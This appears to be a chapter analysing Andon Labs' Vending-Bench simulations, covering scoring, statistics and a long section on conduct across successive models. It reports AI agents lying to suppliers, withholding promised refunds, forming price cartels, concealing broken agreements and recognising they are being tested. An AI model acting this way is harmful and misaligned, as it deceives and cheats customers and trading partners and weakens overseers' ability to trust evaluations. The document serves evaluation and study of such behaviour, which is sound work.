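The store and the café gave Andon Labs no stable baseline for comparing models. Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business, comes much closer to one.

### How the simulation works

The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested whether models that do well on short tasks can also keep a simple business going for months.

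The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for products and wholesalers with a real search engine, then emails the wholesalers. GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about the real companies. Goods reach the agent's storage a few days after it orders them. A helper agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it has sold.

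The customers are an equation. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a sensitivity to price. In simplified form, the number sold in a day is

$$q = b\left(1 - e\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)w$$

where $b$ is normal sales, $p$ the agent's price, $p_0$ the reference price, $e$ the sensitivity, and $w$ the combined effect of the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of goods. The software then adds some random noise and makes sure that sales do not exceed the stock. If normal sales are 10 cans and $e$ is 1.5, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales to 7 cans on an ordinary day.

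The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it could save information in a notepad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which included unsold goods at their wholesale price.

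### How the early models failed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A person who had never seen the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's results varied enormously. Two of its five runs ended with no more than the starting $500, and the worst ended with $476. Given these figures, the standard deviation must have been at least about $1,580, so the average has a standard error of at least

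$$\frac{\$1{,}580}{\sqrt{5}} \approx \$700$$

Sonnet's lead over the human was therefore less than two standard errors, and only one human took part.

In one bad run, Sonnet treated its first order as delivered before it had arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, declared the business closed, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages.

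Most of these collapses began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery. The goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

The run with the FBI report still scored at least $476, higher than the average scores of four other models, because an agent that stops trading loses only $2 a day. The balance is therefore a poor guide to how badly an agent behaved. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, similarly argues that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

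Backlund and Petersson found little sign that the collapses happened because the agent's memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less.

### A harder version

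Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the changes in its summary, *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late or never come, and customers demand refunds. Each run covers a full simulated year, whereas in the first version agents that used many messages per day had fewer days to earn money. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold goods no longer count.

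Because of these changes, scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Andon ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on both versions, which gives a rough idea of how the scores relate, but two models are too few for a reliable conversion.

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, based on a calculation rather than a person playing. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of the benchmark, the estimate assumes earnings of $206 a day after 60 days of studying sales. Over the remaining 305 days, that comes to about $63,000. The best model so far in the series below earned 18% of that amount.

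### The scores

| Model | Release | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About $4,967 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | $5,940 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About $8,017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | $7,204 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $6,144 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 at Max effort, $7,971 at High |
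| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | $2,992 at Max effort, $5,787 at High |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort level |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, and the score for Opus 4.6 comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and the two older OpenAI models come from the machine-written summary and are less certain. GPT-5.5's position follows from two Andon Labs posts. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) puts Opus 4.8 far below GPT-5.5, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) still lists Opus 4.7 as the record holder in June.

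Reports differ on which version of Vending-Bench produced Opus 5's score of $11,181.87. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives it as the average of five runs in which the model operated alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links it to the version in which several agents compete. TechFeed is probably right, because it reports a separate balance of about $7,000 for Opus 5 in the competitive version.

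Before Opus 4.8, the best models' scores rose by about $693 a month, nearly in a straight line, according to the machine-written summary. Extending that trend from Opus 4.6 gives about $11,900 for late July, fairly close to Opus 5's score. But a trend line through record scores can only go up, so the low scores of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 don't affect it.

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245. With five runs of each model, a difference of $\Delta$ exceeds two standard errors only if the standard deviation of single runs is below

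$$\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{2/5}} \approx 0.79\,\Delta$$

Chance could plausibly explain a lead of $245 if single runs varied by more than about $194, which is less than 2% of the balance. The runs almost certainly vary more than that, so the two models are effectively tied. The balance fell by $7,945 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at Max effort, and chance could plausibly explain that drop only if single runs varied by more than about $6,300.

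Some of the higher-scoring models also lied and fixed prices.

### Why Opus 4.8 did worse

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes failures typical of much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". The agent starts with $500, so it must have earned most of that money first, and the run was probably going well before the fraud. If this run was one of the five averaged for a reported score, the payment lowered that score by about $1,800.

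Opus 4.8 was also a weaker negotiator and accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7's. If a can sells for $2.50, an agent that buys it for $1.50 makes $1, while one that negotiates the price down to $0.75 makes $1.75. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, so it could not have sold much even at good prices.

The result surprised Andon, so it repeated the test at a different effort level. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At High effort, which Anthropic made the default for Opus 4.8, the average balance nearly doubled from $2,992 to $5,787. By contrast, Opus 4.7 had earned about $3,000 more at Max than at High.

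The size of the change between the two models therefore depends on the effort level. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the balance fell by 73% at Max but by 27% at High. Opus 4.7 would also have looked no better than Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had reported only its High score.

### Context summaries as a hidden influence

According to Andon, effort had this effect because Opus 4.8 reasoned so much at Max that it lost track of its business. The scaffold limits how much text the model can see (to 69,000 tokens, according to the machine-written summary), and the model's reasoning takes up part of this space. When the space is full, the scaffold compacts the history by replacing it with something shorter. Each compaction can lose information, such as which supplier failed to deliver or what price another had agreed to.

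At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, and also about five times as many as Opus 4.7 used at Max. This led to more than twice as many compactions. Let $r$ be the number of reasoning tokens in a run before the increase, and $o$ the number of other tokens. If $o$ stays the same and compactions are proportional to the total, then

$$\frac{5r + o}{r + o} > 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > \frac{o}{3}$$

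So reasoning would have made up at least a quarter of the text even at the lower level.

The losses can add up quickly. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ chance of surviving 20 compactions and a 13% chance of surviving 40. Saved notes should protect against this, but Opus 4.8 managed its notes badly. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept about a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". An agent that had forgotten about its earlier notes might well behave like this.

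If Andon is right, the unchanged scaffold held back the newer model, because a limit that suited Opus 4.7 was too tight for one that reasoned five times as much. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude's own context-editing feature was also switched off, because Vending-Bench manages context itself. The low score at Max may therefore understate what Opus 4.8 could do in a scaffold designed for it.

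But compaction can explain only part of the fall. Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max, yet it earned $5,150 less. Reducing its effort from Max to High recovered $2,795, or 35% of the $7,945 gap. The other 65% must come from differences other than the amount of reasoning, or from chance.

One such difference may be that Opus 4.8 is easier to deceive. The system card's summary calls it "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 in several situations where it acts as an agent, such as when text it reads contains hidden malicious instructions. A co-founder of Andon wrote in a post listed on Backlist that the system card explains the low score and that weak robustness against adversarial agents was one of the model's problems. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of its capability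 tests.

Forgetfulness and gullibility both lead to payments to fraudsters, but the logs could help distinguish them. If Opus 4.8 often paid suppliers that had already cheated it in the same run, it had probably forgotten the fraud. If most of its losses came from first payments to new suppliers, it was probably too trusting. Andon could also run the model at Max with a larger context limit. If the balance then rose to at least the level seen at High, this would support the compaction hypothesis.

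A charge for output tokens, $100 per million according to the machine-written summary, may also have contributed. If this charge covers reasoning and comes out of the balance, longer reasoning lowers the score even when the agent forgets nothing. But Opus 4.8 would have needed about 28 million extra tokens to lose $2,795 this way, so the charge is unlikely to be the main reason.

Fable 5, the next model, scored about the same at every effort level and well below Opus 4.7 at all of them, so turning down the effort doesn't help every newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first named Max as the model's best level and was then corrected to High, but the choice matters little if the scores are so close. Andon did not say how many reasoning tokens Fable 5 used, so its scores neither confirm nor refute the explanation for Opus 4.8.

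### What the simulation gains and leaves out

The Opus 4.8 result shows the main advantage of a fixed simulation. When the score looked wrong, Andon could rerun the same business with the same model and change only the effort level. Nobody could have done that with the AI Village's fundraiser or the store in San Francisco.

The conditions are not perfectly equal, however. Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher when Andon ran it on Moonshot's own servers than on another company's. Someone who didn't know about the switch could have mistaken the gain for an improvement in the model. The simulation also depends on internet search, so what agents can find changes over time, as it does in the field experiments.

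The largest gap between the simulation and a live shop is the customers. In the first version, an equation set demand, so nobody could ask the agent for a discount. The second version added refund requests, but it still lacks an office full of people who enjoy trying to make the shop fail and learn from one another. It also has no staff to manage, and the helper agent does the physical work on request.

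Sonnet 4.5 turned $500 into an average of about $3,839 in the simulation, but in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom it gave its goods away after a journalist presented forged documents. Andon Labs likewise found in August 2025 that agents on its live machines handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning.

Futurism compared the newsroom's losses with Opus 4.6's $8,000 in the simulation and saw what appeared to be a major improvement. Opus 4.6 was very probably better at running the business, since it also beat Sonnet 4.5 in the simulation. But the comparison with the newsroom can't show how much better, because Opus 4.6 never had to deal with the journalists.

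## Deception and price-fixing across successive models

Claude Opus 4.6 earned about twice as much in Vending-Bench 2 as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of that money came from lying to suppliers and withholding refunds. Petersson said in a 2026 talk that after Opus 4.6, Andon Labs began to study how the models made their money as well as how much. Its reports are probably the longest public record of how successive models behave in one business setting.

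### Competition between agents

Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and undercut one another's prices. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents in the July 2026 round wrote under pseudonyms, which presumably kept them from knowing which models they were dealing with.

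Customers in the Arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine. This makes it tempting to agree on prices, and even more tempting to break the agreement. Reece (2026) relays an example from TechCrunch in which all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When its two rivals agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Suppose that $N$ customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. An agent that keeps the agreement then earns

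$$(2.15 - 1.50) \times \frac{N}{3} \approx 0.22N$$

dollars a day, while an agent that undercuts the others by a cent earns

$$(2.14 - 1.50) \times N = 0.64N$$

until they notice. With no agreement at all, competition would push the price towards $1.50 and nobody would earn much.

Andon instructs the agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance after a year. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (the report it published with the model) quotes slightly different wording, "do what it takes to maximize profits", and a statement that the agent will be judged only on its balance. The reference entry *Andon Labs* describes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that also threatened to shut down underperforming agents.

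The agents had little reason to fear punishment. They had a tool for reporting one another's unfair behaviour, and in the July round they could write to management. But every message to management got the same automated reply, TechRepublic reports, and nobody intervened.

### From refusal to cartels

Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused to collude on ethical grounds. In reasoning that Andon Labs quotes, it described its strategy as honest and ranked integrity above short-term gains. Andon says models before Opus 4.6 often gave such ethical reasons for behaving well.

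Opus 4.6 behaved very differently in February 2026. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its Arena rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into a price cartel. The agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

The agent also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer, buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had been ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%, and the agent placed only one more order.

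The agent also promised a simulated customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund but didn't send it. In its reasoning, it considered telling her that the payment was on its way but rejected this as dishonest. It then decided to pay, because answering more emails would take time, but changed its mind. In its end-of-year review, it listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that they had saved hundreds of dollars.

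Opus 4.7 did the same kinds of things in April. Andon found that it invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 took the same test, quoted real prices and refunded everyone. It also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, a result that *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) dates to 23 April. So an agent did not have to cheat suppliers or customers to win. Andon's one reservation about GPT-5.5 was that it took part in price cartels.

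Andon groups Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It says these models formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5

In the next report, on 28 May, Andon found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, and found no case of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in them. The remaining price-fixing was deliberate. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, noted that the rules did not forbid coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. When it declined to collude, it mostly cited the risk of punishment, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

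Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, so it may have been honest because it was a poor trader. An agent that accepts a supplier's price without bargaining has no reason to invent a rival offer. This can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.8 managed its cartels competently and GPT-5.5 was both honest and successful. Petersson points to another possible cause. He says the model's system card describes the removal of a part of its training meant to develop business skills. If that training had rewarded hard bargaining, removing it could have both lowered profits and improved conduct.

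Andon Labs reported on 9 June that deceptive negotiation had returned with Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so dependent on it that it could dictate his prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

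Andon was most struck by how Fable 5 justified itself. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids misconduct only when it is easy to detect, regardless of the harm. Another possible explanation is that safety training covers insurance fraud better than bluffing in a negotiation, because insurance fraud is recognizable as a crime by its name, while a bluff looks like ordinary business.

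Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in late July. Andon counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, 2 by Sol and 1 by Kimi K3. After breaking one with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not disclose this for a week while it and Sol undercut Kimi, according to TechFeed. It also set up a wholesale business unprompted and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Like Fable 5, it invented competing offers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the agents.

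Opus 4.6 falsely promised refunds to customers who complained, whereas Opus 5 ignored the complaints. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, while Sol paid $655 and still won the round. At $3.50 per refund, the amount Bonnie was owed, those totals would cover about 2 and 187 refunds.

| Model | Reported | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers | Refunds | Known Arena rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
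| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Released September 2025 | Declined | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Organised a cartel | Yes | Promised but withheld | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Paid none | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Took part | None found | Paid all | Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Yes | Deception reported, details unclear | Lied about paying | None reported |
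| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Less often | None found | No lies found | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Proposed it | Yes | Considered skipping one | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Proposed a floor, then undercut it | None reported | Paid $655 | Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes, with 11 broken agreements | Yes | Ignored most | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |

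The Claude models' conduct worsened from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, improved with Opus 4.8, and worsened again with Fable 5 two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard for the version without competitors, with an average of $15,515, but Andon does not appear to have published anything about the model's conduct.

### How strong the evidence of a change is

Most of these findings show only that a model did something at least once, but counts of price-fixing cartels are also available for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Andon ran 24 more simulations because five Arena runs are few. These were presumably the internal business simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

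Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge such a difference. Suppose the two models are equally prone to form cartels, so that the 13 runs with a cartel fell to one model or the other purely by chance. The test asks how often dividing the 24 runs at random into two groups of 12 would put at least 9 of the 13 in Fable 5's group:

$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{12} \frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{12}{13-k}}{\binom{24}{13}} = \frac{124{,}224}{2{,}496{,}144} \approx 0.05$$

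If the two models were identical, a split at least this uneven in Opus 4.8's direction would be equally likely, so the two-sided probability is about 0.10. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they call a difference established. Someone could defend using only the one-sided figure, because the Arena runs had already pointed to Fable 5, but that figure is right at the threshold.

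Fable 5 is probably more likely to form cartels than Opus 4.8, but the evidence is fairly weak. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, Andon would need about 20 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of a clear result.

Andon also found that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents. This alone could produce more cartels. Opus 4.8 avoided a cartel in two thirds of its runs. If an agent sent six times as many emails and each was no more likely to lead to a cartel, it would avoid one in only

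$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 9\%$$

of runs and form one in the other 91%, which is more than the 75% observed for Fable 5. The calculation treats emails as independent, which they are not, but it shows that the count of cartels does not require a greater readiness to collude in each email.

The share of emails about coordination is therefore more informative, and Andon reports that it was more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 sent 100 emails and 5 of them were about coordination, Fable 5 would have sent about 600, with more than 60 about coordination. This suggests a real difference in what Fable 5 wrote to its rivals, though one long argument about a broken agreement could account for many of those emails. The total number of emails also matters, because an agent that seeks out its competitors more often creates more chances to collude, and customers pay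 the higher price that results whatever the share.

The count of broken agreements is weaker evidence of a difference between models than it first appears. If each of the 14 breaches had been equally likely to come from Opus 5, Sol or Kimi K3, Opus 5 would have been responsible for 11 or more about once in 1,400 tries. But this calculation assumes the breaches were independent, and a quarrel in one run could cause several. It is also unclear how many agreements each model made, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

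Breaking a price-fixing agreement betrays the partners but lowers prices for customers, and competition authorities encourage cartel members to defect. The week of silence towards Kimi K3 is better evidence of deceptiveness than the count of 11.

Finding no deception in a few runs of Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that the model doesn't deceive. If Andon examined five runs and found no lies, the true share of runs with a lie could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The finding would be more reassuring with more runs, or if a model that lies tended to do so several times per run.

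The rivals changed from release to release, too. An agent can form a cartel only if another agent agrees. If it approaches two rivals and each one's chance of accepting rises from 10% to 60%, its chance of getting at least one partner rises from 19% to 84%, even though its own conduct hasn't changed. The same model, GPT-5.5, took part in cartels in April but refused every proposal in June, so different rivals, different offers or luck must explain the change. Andon could remove much of this uncertainty by having every new Claude model compete against the same two older models.

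### What the models wrote about being in a simulation

Several models also suspected that the business was not real, which affects how far the results apply to live businesses. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". While considering collusion, Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to message competitors and wondered whether they could report it.

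These two lines of thought could push a model's conduct in opposite directions. If a model believes that nobody can be hurt, it may lie where it would be honest with a real customer, and so behave worse in the test than in live use. A model that expects the test's designers to punish misconduct or grade its honesty may behave better than it would when nobody seems to be watching.

Differences in awareness can also pass for differences in honesty. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a simulation, $m_s$ its rate of misconduct in those runs and $m_r$ its rate in the others. The observed rate is

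$$m = a\,m_s + (1 - a)\,m_r$$

Two models could form cartels at different rates only because one believes more often that it is in a simulation. Suppose both form cartels in 80% of the runs they believe are simulated and in 20% of the rest. If the first believes this in 25% of its runs and the second in 90%, their observed rates are 35% and 74%. These are very close to the rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the two hypothetical models would behave identically in a business they believed was real. Andon says Fable 5's excuses often came from increased simulation awareness. A first check would be to sort the 24 runs by whether the model had voiced a suspicion that it was in a simulation.

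It would be only a first check, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined this in Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's system card reports the results. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. How often Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion also depended on the test. Apollo Research, another external tester, saw it do so often enough in its own trials that it declined to give a formal assessment.

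Andon disagrees with people who find misconduct in a simulation harmless, because models may not reliably tell a simulation from reality. Nobody has established that they can make this distinction the way people can tell a video game from real life. The AI Village offers some support for this worry, since Gemini 3.1 Pro described its situation there as a simulation while dealing with real people and websites. An agent that lies only to customers it believes are fictional will also lie to real customers it mistakes for fictional ones. The UK institute's figures also support Andon's argument, because a model that picks out the test 80% of the time is wrong in one case out of five, even when it can compare both conversations.

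The reply justifies caution, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen in a live shop. To help find out, Andon has begun simulating copies of its real businesses. Each simulation continues from a live agent's complete history up to a chosen moment, so the agent starts with months of real experience. Petersson says this greatly reduces the agent's awareness that it is in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

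Andon used the method after a Gemini model running one of its radio stations agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. It replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. If a model refused all 25 times, its true rate of compliance is probably below about 12%. These trials tested responses to a harmful request, not lying or collusion. Replaying a negotiation between the San Francisco store's agent and a supplier would show whether newer Claude models invent competing offers when they have good reason to believe the supplier is real.

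Petersson demonstrated a copy of that store on stage. When he asked its agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, the agent replied that it was running a very real store. The reply is weak evidence of what the model would do, because Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested were a poor indicator of its ability to spot a test.

### Whether the instruction invites the conduct

An agent told to do whatever it takes, and told that only its balance counts, may reasonably conclude that its employer wants hard bargaining and does not care about refunds. Anthropic made a version of this objection in the Opus 4.6 system card, where it called the wording unusually direct in inviting "single-minded optimization". Anthropic was not certain how much the wording had contributed. It also treated the results as a reason for concern and warned developers to be more careful with such instructions for Opus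 4.6 than for earlier models. A related objection is that the Arena is a game and bluffing in a game is not dishonest.

Models with similar instructions behaved very differently, which counts against the first objection. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer in the same test in which Opus 4.7 refunded none. The instruction may well be necessary for the misconduct, but it isn't sufficient, because models also differ in how they interpret a demand for profit. Petersson adds that the prompt contains no request for collusion or lies, which are merely profitable, as tax fraud is for a real business that gets away with it. Real owners will also give agents careless instructions.

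The comparison with games is weaker than it looks. Bluffing at poker is acceptable because all the players have agreed to it, but nobody had told the agents that their customers and suppliers had agreed to be bluffed. Fable 5 also did not treat price-fixing as a permitted move, since it had called the practice unethical even in a simulation.

The objection still limits what can be concluded from the results, which show how models behave under strong pressure to make money. A few words in the prompt might change that behaviour. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI models manage other AIs, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. Andon could run each new model both with its usual prompt and with an added sentence that forbids lying and price-fixing. A model that stopped at once would be much less worrying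 than one that kept fixing prices under another name.

### Why Anthropic's audits found something different

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed gives Opus 5 an overall score of 2.3 for misaligned behaviour and reports worse scores for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Andon published its account of invented offers and broken agreements within days of the release. Opus 5 had behaved clearly worse than Opus 4.8 in Andon's simulation, despite improving on Anthropic's measure.

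Both can be right, because the methods measure different things. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes the automated audit of that model, and the audit of Opus 5 was probably similar. An AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training, put Opus 4.6 through about 2,400 investigations based on some 770 written scenarios. The same auditor then scored each transcript, and Anthropic averaged the scores.

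One of the audit's measures was deception towards the user. In Vending-Bench, the closest thing to a user is the owner who wants a large balance, and Andon's examples are mostly lies to suppliers, customers and rivals on the owner's behalf. A model could become more honest with the people it works for and less honest with everyone else. Anthropic's broader score for misaligned behaviour might capture some of these lies, but averaging would dilute them. Suppose that 20 of the 770 scenarios involve running a business, and that a new model scores 5 points worse on those and the same on all the others. Its average would worsen by only

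$$\frac{20 \times 5}{770} \approx 0.13$$

points, which a small improvement elsewhere would hide. Anthropic itself warns that the averages don't distinguish rare but severe behaviour from behaviour that is frequent but mild.

The same divergence had already appeared with Opus 4.6. In the audit, its level of deception towards users was within the margin of error of Opus 4.5's, while Andon reported more frequent and more serious misconduct than in earlier models. Anthropic published both findings in the same system card.

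The audit covers far more situations than Andon's simulation and gives margins of error, but its scores depend on another Claude model's judgement. Andon's simulation tracks a model through a simulated year of opportunities for misconduct, but it uses few runs, one kind of business and an extreme instruction. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that misconduct was stronger in the Arena than in the version without competitors, so Andon's results also depend on the setting.

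Anthropic's audit is the better guide for a company that wants Opus 5 to answer employees' questions. Andon's results are more relevant if the company wants it to negotiate with suppliers or set prices, and they are a reason to check what the agent tells people outside the company. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by scoring lies to third parties separately from lies to users, and by reporting separate results for the business scenarios for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.

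## How to separate the model from everything else that changed

Most comparisons so far changed the scaffold, the setting or the customers along with the model. The table shows what each comparison kept fixed and how much of the result is due to the model.

| Comparison | What stayed fixed | What changed besides the model | Runs per model | Credit due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, phases one and two | Kind of business, first site | Tools, instructions, extra agents, new sites, tired testers | One per phase, with two models in phase two | Unknown for profit; newer models did not end the gullibility |
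| Wall Street Journal trial | Newsroom, machine | CEO agent, tools, customers' practice | One | Perhaps some resistance to simple tricks |
| AI Village fundraisers | Goal, and roughly the team size and hours | Audience, chat, approval rule, charity, memory | One team each year | Unknown for donations; probably fewer stalls |
| Alpha Arena, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Starting money per account | Markets, information, memory, instructions | One account, then four | Unknown |
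| Alpha Arena, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 | Stocks, dates, contests | Nothing known | Four accounts each | A 12-point lead, unless it was luck |
| Andon Labs' store | Premises, business | Inherited notes, time since opening | One | Unknown |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated market, scaffold | Search results, sometimes the effort level | Five | Large differences, within that scaffold |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated market, instructions | Rival agents | Usually five or six | Differences in conduct within one round |

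The comparisons that best isolate the model are the one between the two Groks and Vending-Bench 2. The Groks traded in a real market, but for only two weeks. Vending-Bench 2 runs each model for five simulated years, but all its results come from one scaffold.

### The four combinations of model and scaffold

Suppose a shop gets a new model and a new scaffold at the same time, as Anthropic's did. The invented figures below show the average weekly profit for each combination.

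| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | $40 |
| New model | $20 | $100 |

Changing the model and the scaffold together raises profit from −$50 to $100, a gain of $150. The model's share of that gain depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first would have added $70, and the scaffold would then have added $80. Changing the scaffold first would have added $90, and the model would then have added $60.

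The difference between these two shares is an interaction, which means that the effect of the model depends on the scaffold:

$$(100 - 40) - \big(20 - (-50)\big) = 60 - 70 = -10$$

The interaction can be negative when the two improvements partly do the same job. For example, a scaffold that always shows purchase costs prevents some sales at a loss, and a better model would have avoided some of those sales without it. The interaction can also be positive. If the old model can't use a web browser and the new one can, a scaffold with a browser helps only the new one. If the last cell had been $200, the model's share would have been $70 or $160.

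The two shares are equally correct. An owner who keeps the old scaffold gains $70 from the new model, and one who has already improved the scaffold gains $60. The average, $65, is a reasonable way to split the credit, but no owner would gain exactly that amount.

A before-and-after comparison fills only the top left and bottom right cells. The bridge runs fill the other two. An experimenter who adds only the run with the old model in the new scaffold learns that the new model is worth $60 more than the old one in that scaffold, which is often the figure an owner needs. Measuring the interaction between model and scaffold requires both bridge runs.

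It also takes much more data than measuring the average effect of the model. Let weekly profit have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and suppose each combination runs for $n$ independent weeks. The standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

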